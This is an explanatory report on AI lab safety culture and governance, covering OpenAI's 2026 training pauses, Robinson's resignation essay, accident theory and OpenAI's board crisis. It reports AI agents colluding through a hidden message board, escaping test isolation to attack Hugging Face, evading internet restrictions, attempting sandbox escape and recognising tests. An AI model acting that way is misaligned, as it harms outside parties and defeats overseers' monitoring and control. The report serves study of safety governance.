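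Most of the training pauses came after something had gone wrong. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, OpenAI told reporters that the August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In its own post, OpenAI lists the Hugging Face incident first of the two developments that led to the safeguards, and says it paused the runs with code execution "immediately following" the incident. Forlini adds that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns.

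Before the incident, OpenAI monitored only what it considered the riskiest work, not every run in which a model used tools. Its agents had collaborated for months through a message board that staff did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called watching agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring". When the expanded system raises an alert, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI could have built much of this earlier if it had been willing to accept the expense and the delay, which is what the critics had been saying since 2024.

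The pauses were also short. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training its next, more powerful model on August 28, ten days after announcing the first pause. OpenAI says it used the time to repair a test environment, which two weeks is enough to do, so the pause wasn't necessarily a token one. But because it was short, it cost OpenAI far less than missing a product cycle would have.

At least one earlier delay had no known incident to explain it. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download and modify, because the company wanted more time for safety tests. Before releasing it that August, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Adler had accused the company of dropping this kind of test, which its new framework still included only for open-weight models. OpenAI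 was probably more patient because it could not recall the weights once they were public. When a model runs on its own computers, it can fix problems after release.

Since September OpenAI has begun to make some of the decisions earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A launch date would then put less pressure on testers, because a model without good evidence behind it would not reach launch. OpenAI calls full safety cases of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star". David Robinson, who objects to iterative deployment itself, published his resignation essay five days after the paper appeared.

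## Trial and error compared with nuclear power and aviation

Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", appeared in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, on its Safety Systems team. He says he led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, which set rules the company worked under, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

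The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants* wrongly calls the former OpenAI employee an engineer. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* says he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that he led the people who described OpenAI's models and their risks to outsiders. He is therefore a good source on how the company prepared its launches, but a weaker one on whether a particular technical barrier should have worked. He was sceptical about AI catastrophe when he joined in 2023, but could not rule it out when he left.

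### Robinson's argument

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures grow larger as the systems become more capable.

The guarantee is close to true by definition, since a company that strengthens its safeguards when problems appear must have problems first. The claim about scale needs evidence, but nobody has measured how the number of serious failures or the damage from each changes between generations of models. If OpenAI's fixes halved the number of failures with each generation while the damage from each failure tripled, total damage would rise by half every generation, even though anyone who only counted failures would see steady improvement. If the damage per failure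 less than doubled, total damage would fall and trial and error would be working.

Robinson's evidence was two recent incidents, the break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The second was apparently the September incident in which a model got around its internet restrictions. Both were more serious than anything a chatbot had done two years earlier, but two incidents in one summer are too few to establish a trend.

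He blamed the speed at which his former colleagues worked and what they had never learned, not their motives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that they "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". He argued that AI companies do not know how to run a hazardous operation, "but other people do", meaning people from nuclear power and aviation. He also thought the moment called for a humility that does not come naturally to people who have succeeded through "extreme confidence". A developer could easily test his remark about experience by publishing how many of its safety staff have worked in a reactor control room or investigated an air crash.

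Robinson wants frontier labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him calling for "something much closer to perfection the first time". He would hire experts from those industries and, as People Matters reports, develop "new science" for controlling AI systems that work by themselves. He admits he is still working out how this would operate in practice, according to C5N's Argentine report *Renunció otro especialista en seguridad de OpenAI*.

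His essay emphasised culture over new laws. A week later, in the WBOI interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that government could make redundancy "an expectation". The two positions are compatible, because companies build habits around what inspectors check. But the later one is more practical, because a company can agree that its culture needs work without changing anything in particular.

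OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (The Indian Express). *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company said it was tightening security in its test systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. These measures are sensible, and some are the kind of layers Robinson wants. But OpenAI adopted most of them after an accident, so they do not rebut his description of how it learns.

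### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but hundreds of them coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had not set up for them and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR, which investigated afterwards, estimated that 1,200 agents were on the board and 700 joined the attack. Altman called it OpenAI's "most severe" incident, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*.

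At least three layers of protection should have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face: the separation between agents, the barrier around the test, and monitoring. All three failed during one test. The dates reflect especially badly on the monitoring. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, a week after the attack had ended.

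A missing monitor also weakens the other layers. If nobody notices agents getting past the first barrier, nobody repairs it, and only the second barrier is left. OpenAI may have believed for months that it had three layers of protection when it had fewer.

The filters and usage rules that OpenAI applies to its public products did not help, because the company was still testing the model. "Iterative deployment" is therefore a slightly misleading name for what went wrong in July. OpenAI was learning by trial and error before it deployed the model, and the people harmed had not agreed to take part.

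### Why safeguards fail together

Redundancy means having more than one safeguard against the same danger. Suppose each of three safeguards fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely, all three fail together with probability

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that something disables all three at once, 1 time in 1,000. It might be a power cut, or a wrong assumption that the designers of all three shared. The chance of total failure is then

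1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000,

which is about 1,001 in a million. The system is roughly a thousand times more dangerous than the first calculation suggested, and almost all of the danger comes from the shared cause. Adding more safeguards of the same kind soon stops helping:

| Number of safeguards | Total failures per million, all independent | Total failures per million, with the shared cause |
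|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Adding a fourth safeguard here barely lowers the total chance of failure, while halving the chance of the shared cause nearly halves it. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded almost all of its emergency generators. The plant had plenty of generators, but most were in places the same wave could reach.

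At AI companies, too, a single cause can weaken several safeguards at once. A launch date can shorten every test. A company may use one model to monitor another that learned from much the same data and has the same blind spots. Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently afterwards. A model that could do this reliably would defeat every safeguard that depends on test results, however many tests the company ran.

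AI also differs from nuclear power in a way that makes Robinson's case more worrying. Unlike a leak in a cooling pipe, an agent that has broken through one barrier may well try the next, and it has already shown some of the skill required. Suppose the first of three barriers fails 1 time in 100, but an agent that gets through it then has an even chance against each of the other two. All three now fail 1 time in 400, even without an external event to cause it. Robinson asked on the radio what happens if a model is better at getting out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that contains it, than people are at keeping it in, and adding more sandboxes built the same way would be a poor solution to that problem.

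### Titanic and Apollo

William Saunders had made a similar comparison two years before Robinson. In a July 2024 podcast, he said he had sometimes asked himself during his three years at OpenAI whether the company was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic, and had decided it was more like the Titanic. He thought Apollo's engineers had assessed the risks carefully and built in enough redundancy to bring the Apollo 13 crew home after an explosion in space, while the Titanic's owners were competing to build bigger ships and trusted their safeguards too much.

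The Titanic had 16 watertight compartments and could float with the first four flooded, but the iceberg opened more than four along one side. It carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board, which satisfied British rules written for much smaller ships. A frontier AI developer could likewise comply fully with a safety framework written for less capable models than the ones it now has.

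Apollo supports Saunders's argument less well, because NASA also learned partly by trial and error. A fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, and much of the care he admires came from the redesign that followed. But NASA stopped flying crews for more than a year and a half to fix the problems it had found.

On September 17, 2024, Saunders testified under oath to a Senate judiciary subcommittee that for long periods, security weaknesses would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to bypass OpenAI's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He credited OpenAI with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He also said that AGI might be as little as three years away and that nobody knew how to make it safe.

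The security claim is the most useful because it concerns something he could observe in his own job, and OpenAI's internal records could prove it wrong. If it is true, a single dishonest employee could for a time have taken the company's most valuable file. Redundancy is meant to remove that kind of single point of failure. His three-year estimate cannot be proved wrong before September 2027.

### What accident researchers have found

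In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a fault its engineers knew about. Rubber seals in the booster rockets were supposed to suffer no damage from hot gas, but on several flights they did. Each time the shuttle came back safely, and engineers and managers took this as evidence that some damage was acceptable, a process Vaughan called the **normalisation of deviance**. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven people died. Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed their procedures and recorded the damage openly, but this was not enough to stop them from coming to accept it.

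Such a process could start with a result Anthropic has published. Asianet Newsable reports that the company's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5 percent of test runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one attempt in 100 runs is about 78 percent. Anthropic released the model after measuring this behaviour, but one such decision doesn't show that its standards are slipping. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what rate would have stopped the release and whether Anthropic set that limit before it saw the result. If Anthropic accepts a higher rate in its next model because nothing bad happened with this one, it will be reasoning as NASA did.

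The idea of **safety culture** came from another test that went wrong. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators were checking whether a slowing turbine could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. They disabled several protections to complete the test. Later investigators put more of the blame on the reactor's design, including a dangerous flaw that nobody had properly explained to the operators. In 1991 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals which ensure that, as an overriding priority, safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance".

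Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in India, which began before the joint safety board had reviewed it, doesn't meet that definition. It was the board's job to decide how much attention the test deserved, though Microsoft's defenders could say that a small test deserved little. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which quotes an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, describes a similar attitude at OpenAI in 2023, when Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency".

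Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways nobody planned (complexity), and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. In 1966, a metal plate fitted as a precaution in the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

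The Hugging Face incident meets the complexity condition, since hundreds of agents cooperated in a way their designers had not intended. It only partly meets the tight coupling condition, because the attack lasted about three days, which gave people ample time to intervene if anyone had been watching. The accident was therefore avoidable, and Robinson's explanation fits it better than Perrow's does. Perrow's may fit future accidents better, because faster and more capable agents would leave people less time to react.

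In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley asked instead why some dangerous organisations have so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, and called them **high-reliability organisations**. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described this habit as deference to expertise, meaning that in a crisis, whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever their rank.

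OpenAI did the reverse in April 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Some of its expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the automated tests looked good and users in a trial had liked it. It had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI published this account itself and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when the numbers looked good. The pause-first rule it adopted for agents in 2026 is even closer to flight-deck practice.

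Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons. The record supported Perrow's theory more, partly because military organisations had reasons to play down their mistakes and so learned less from them. Companies have similar reasons to play down mistakes when they have a share price to protect.

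### The case for learning from use

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a general argument for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society that demands proof of safety before trying anything loses what it could learn only by trying, and becomes less able to deal with surprises. In his view, a society has to accept small, frequent failures to avoid large ones.

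AI companies have good reasons to agree. Within days of ChatGPT's launch in 2022, users found they could get round its refusals by asking it to play a character. A hundred expert testers can't match the ingenuity of millions of customers, and some dangers, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, take months of ordinary use to develop. OpenAI also argues that releasing systems gradually lets society adapt to each one, while holding them back would cause a bigger shock later. In Kantrowitz's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that "we need to see it in the real world" to develop the technology further. He was talking about making products more useful, though, which is a commercial reason to release them, separate from learning about hazards.

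A second reason is technical. Reactor designers can calculate how much heat a core will produce and estimate how often each pump will fail, but nobody can work out from a neural network's weights how often it will disobey. A lab that copied a nuclear plant's planning would have to guess many of the numbers, and watching the system in use is one of the few ways to get better ones. The industries Robinson chose also learned much of what they know from accidents, and they still make mistakes. Boeing let a single sensor trigger the automatic system that pushed down the nose of its 737 Max, a plane it was hurrying to sell against a new Airbus. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

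Robinson partly agrees, and told his radio interviewer that iterative deployment "worked well when we were dealing with chatbots". He thinks it stopped being good enough once AI systems could act in the world, because the worst failure would then be an irreversible loss of control. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o because it ran on OpenAI's own computers, but it would be unable to withdraw an agent that had copied itself elsewhere. If every generation of models had a 2 percent chance of a failure that nobody could reverse, the chance of at least one over 20 generations would be about 33 percent.

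The lack of settled engineering is also an argument against relying on trial and error. If developers can't calculate how a model will fail, they can't calculate how badly, so they can't promise that the next error will be small enough to learn from. Robinson thinks the industry has yet to define alignment properly, let alone achieve it. Asianet Newsable quotes his warning that making models smarter adds to the danger until somebody solves these problems.

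Robinson's most quoted line was "if this is the situation, then the time for trial and error is over", but most headlines left out the condition. He also said that loss of control, the danger he fears most, is probably still "a little ways out". He and OpenAI therefore disagree more about when trial and error has to stop than about whether it can work. Robinson's argument is the stronger one for tests that could harm outsiders. Developers can still learn from use through smaller trials, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra's full hacking abilities to only a small group. But the Hugging Face incident shows that they first have to be able to keep a trial small.

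The nuclear industry changed its habits after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when American operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants. David Victor, a policy scholar at the University of California San Diego, says in KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?* that they did this because the public judged the whole industry by its worst performer. The inspections were informal and non-binding at first. AI developers have the same interest in one another's conduct, since one company's rogue agents frighten every company's customers. But most American electricity companies at the time were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor, whereas an Anthropic inspector at OpenAI would see a direct competitor's secrets.

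## Boards and safety committees: who can overrule the chief executive

An AI company's directors have the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back in charge within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

### OpenAI's chain of command in 2023

The board of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company, including the for-profit business that outsiders had invested in. Its directors had to serve OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, even if investors lost money. Microsoft had put in $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), but had no seat on the board.

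As chief executive, Altman answered to the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. They could stop any release by ordering him to hold it and dismissing him if he refused, but only if they knew about the release beforehand. Major releases also needed approval from the deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

Helen Toner, an OpenAI director from 2021, testified in 2026 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the release came without any communication to it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis was hardly a neutral witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, since she works for him and has four children with him, but Toner has no such tie to him.

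ChatGPT added a chat window to a kind of model OpenAI already sold, and few people at the company expected it to become famous, so managers might reasonably have thought it too minor to bring to the board. The directors complained that managers had made that judgment for them. They had similarly learned about Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India from an employee.

### Why four directors voted to remove Altman

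By autumn 2023 the board had six members, three who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outside directors (Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora). Three other outside directors had left that year and OpenAI had not replaced them, so the remaining three needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss anyone.

Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said that one or more of the outside directors had asked him for supporting evidence. He gave them a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it by disappearing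 email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear".

Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). On a podcast in May 2024, she had said more specifically that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and had misled other directors in an attempt to push her off the board. McCauley similarly testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

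OpenAI's lawyer tried to connect Toner with Anthropic. She had once worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In October 2023 Toner also co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's caution and criticised OpenAI's. Sutskever said that publishing it as an OpenAI director was "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that he had at some point supported removing her from the board. Publishing the paper was a poor decision for a serving director. But Sutskever's criticism of it makes his evidence against Altman more believable, because he was clearly not just saying what would help Toner.

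Sutskever also had money at stake. When he testified, he put his OpenAI shares at about $7 billion, and he gained nothing as a shareholder by calling the company's chief executive a liar, though he now runs a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. The weakness in his evidence is that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and he didn't check her claims with the other people involved.

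Murati testified too, and said that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Her testimony and Sutskever's memo therefore count as roughly one well-placed source. Toner and McCauley add separate evidence only where they describe what Altman told or failed to tell the board.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Many people assumed in 2023 that the directors had discovered something dangerous. The closest thing to such a discovery in the testimony concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced eleven days before the dismissal.

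Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Sutskever's memo had a section on the episode. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about it, he admitted that he had never spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose legal opinion was in dispute. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

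Murati heard Altman's statement herself, so the evidence that he misled her is fairly good. The evidence that OpenAI released an unreviewed model is much weaker. Musk's lawyer put that claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, but Schizer could only assume it was true. On that assumption, he said a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. The directors took a similar view, concluding without needing to find a dangerous model that they couldn't supervise safety through a chief executive whose reports they distrusted.

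### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, the four directors dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chairman and announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft had almost no warning. Brockman resigned that evening, and McCauley testified that the directors then heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

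Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting this happen would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, since its purpose was to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company, but it alarmed people who worked there. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought she was wrong in this case. The remaining directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

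On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 800 employees signed a letter calling for the directors to resign, according to Good Morning America. The signers said they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

Their equity gave them a strong reason to sign. Investors had been about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Suppose an engineer held vested equity worth $2 million at that price and saw a 90 percent chance that it would become worthless if Altman stayed away. Its expected value was then $200,000 without him and $2 million with him. Even an engineer who privately agreed with the directors would have wanted Altman back, and Microsoft's job offer meant that signing carried little risk. The letter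 shows that the directors had lost the staff's support, but it is poor evidence of what the staff thought about Altman's honesty. Many probably had no firm view, because the board had told them so little.

Microsoft's offer frightened the directors, and it also gave anyone on the board who cared only about safety a reason to give in. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and held licences to its technology, so Altman's team could have carried on there with the same people and much the same models. If the directors had held firm, the nonprofit might have been left controlling a company without staff, while its former staff built AGI for a business with no duty to the mission.

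Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI's board agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive, but not yet as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Sutskever said he had changed sides to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, had wanted him to remain chief executive all along and feared that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

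Some of this was the directors' own fault. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed their inexperience. A few documented examples in the first announcement would have given staff and investors something to judge besides the value of their shares. Toner has said the directors kept the plan secret because Altman would have worked to undermine it. That may explain why they gave no warning, but not why they stayed silent afterwards.

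Altman drew a similar lesson in a podcast interview that came up at the trial. According to California Insider, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this "its own kind of governance failure". OpenAI's lawyer then had him point out that the old board had formally made every decision, including rehiring him and appointing its successors.

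### The WilmerHale review and the replies

Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation of the affair and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it (OpenAI, 2023). They had joined the board through the deal that brought Altman back, which gave them a reason to want the matter closed, though it did not make them biased. WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024).

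According to OpenAI's published summary, WilmerHale found that the directors dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust. They had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that their announcement had accurately described their reasons. It faulted them for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

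OpenAI's new board declared "full confidence" in Altman on the basis of WilmerHale's findings, which are less favourable to him than that declaration suggests. In the summary, WilmerHale's lawyers do not say whether the directors were right to distrust him, and very little conduct would oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive. Their finding on safety refutes the theory that the directors had seen a frightening model, but it doesn't contradict Toner's claim that Altman had misinformed them about safety processes, because her objection was to the misinformation.

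Altman apologised that month for his handling of a dispute with a former director, saying he could have managed it with "more grace and care". In court he denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to disclose and called the dismissal "amateur city", as *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports.

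In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. They were well placed to judge this, but only for the period after his return, when he had strong reason to be careful with his directors.

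### The former employees' brief and the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business in return for shares in it. Musk was already suing to stop the company's move towards profit. In April 2025 twelve former employees asked to file a brief as friends of the court, which would not make them parties to the case or give them a claim to damages. The headline of *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社, overstates their role by describing them as following Musk into the lawsuit.

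The twelve, who included Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, argued that nonprofit control was essential to OpenAI's mission and that removing it would violate that mission. They also said that OpenAI's leaders had used the nonprofit structure to recruit them and had told staff that it made the company different from its competitors. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, who by then worked at Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a declaration. The account of what leaders promised recruits was the more useful part of the brief because it is easier to check than a judgment of character.

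OpenAI reversed its position on May 5, 2025, and said the nonprofit would keep control. The brief may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware had much more power over OpenAI because they supervise charities and companies registered in their states. They reviewed the plan for about a year and agreed terms with the company before the restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025.

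Under those terms, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the directors of the business, OpenAI Group. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. But it applies only if someone decides that a question is about safety, and a launch date or a computing budget can easily be treated as an ordinary business matter.

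Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up a lot of value in 2025, and in its 2023 deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the Foundation's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked what part of the mission it could not afford. Schizer said that the Foundation could have had more. The twelve had written mainly about who would control a dangerous model, which neither Schizer nor the lawyer discussed in this exchange.

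Musk's trial opened on April 27, 2026, and ended without a ruling on OpenAI's conduct. On May 18 a nine-person jury unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors took less than two hours, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the case was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, while Musk insisted there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. The jury did not decide either point, and Musk said he would appeal.

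### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, days after Jan Leike's resignation. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was one of the four directors who led it (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) pointed out the problem with having him help oversee his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor who had joined the board in August, became the committee's chairman, and OpenAI said the committee could now delay a launch.

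After the restructuring, the chain looks like this:

| Who | Power over a release | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group (staff) | Recommends, but can't block | Test results from the safety teams |
| Chief executive or a deputy | Approves or refuses | The advisory group |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can demand safeguards or halt the release, even if the company's rules allow it | Briefings from managers and reports it requests |
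| OpenAI Group board | Can overrule or dismiss the chief executive | Managers |
| OpenAI Foundation board | Can reverse safety decisions and replace OpenAI Group's directors | Its committee and OpenAI's managers |

The committee's power to hold back one model for a month is an improvement on 2023, when the directors' strongest option was to dismiss Altman. Dismissing him put every employee's equity at risk, while few people would threaten to resign over a delayed model. Internetua, a Ukrainian site relaying TechCrunch, reports that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra.

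The Foundation's board has limited independence from the business it is supposed to control. When the new structure took effect, almost everyone on it, including Altman, also sat on the business's board. The exception was Kolter, who sits only on the Foundation's board and attends OpenAI Group's meetings as a non-voting observer, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Campbell told the court that she had worried about the directors who arrived after the 2023 crisis because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, a concern that Kolter's appointment partly addresses.

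The committee also depends heavily on managers for information. Kolter receives whatever OpenAI Group's directors receive, and his committee can demand reports, but it has to know what to ask for. Staff can go around their managers, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did when he sent the board a memo about security. That wouldn't have helped in July 2026, because OpenAI's staff took days to realise that their agents had attacked Hugging Face.

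In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed. Because its proceedings are confidential, he would not say whether it had ever halted or changed one. As of September 11, 2026, he had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. Outsiders can therefore read about the committee's powers but cannot tell how willing it is to use them.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

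In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced a second safety specialist, Paul Christiano, who would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee and be a non-voting observer at OpenAI Group. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The attorneys general had given OpenAI a year from the restructuring to put at least two people on the Foundation's board who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's. Christiano appears to be the second such member, announced about seven weeks before the deadline.

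In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that his joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

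Christiano's appointment makes it harder for managers to mislead the committee about technical matters, because he has spent much of his career studying how AI systems could deceive their overseers. But he has one vote, and the only way he can publicly show that he lost an argument is to leave. The appointment also limits his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. He remains an adviser there, but to avoid a conflict of interest he will withdraw from all model evaluations and from anything to do with OpenAI.

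### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He left in 2024 to join the government. Anthropic designed the Trust to solve the same problem as OpenAI's nonprofit, but it works differently. The trustees elect directors through a special class of shares that pays them nothing. The number of directors they could elect was to grow from one to a majority of the board as time passed and Anthropic raised money. Existing trustees choose new ones after consulting the company.

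The Trust's power is therefore indirect. Trustees can't halt a release or dismiss Dario Amodei, but they can elect directors who could. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they have no direct authority over any model. If they disagree with a decision, they can only advise, or replace directors and wait for the new ones to act.

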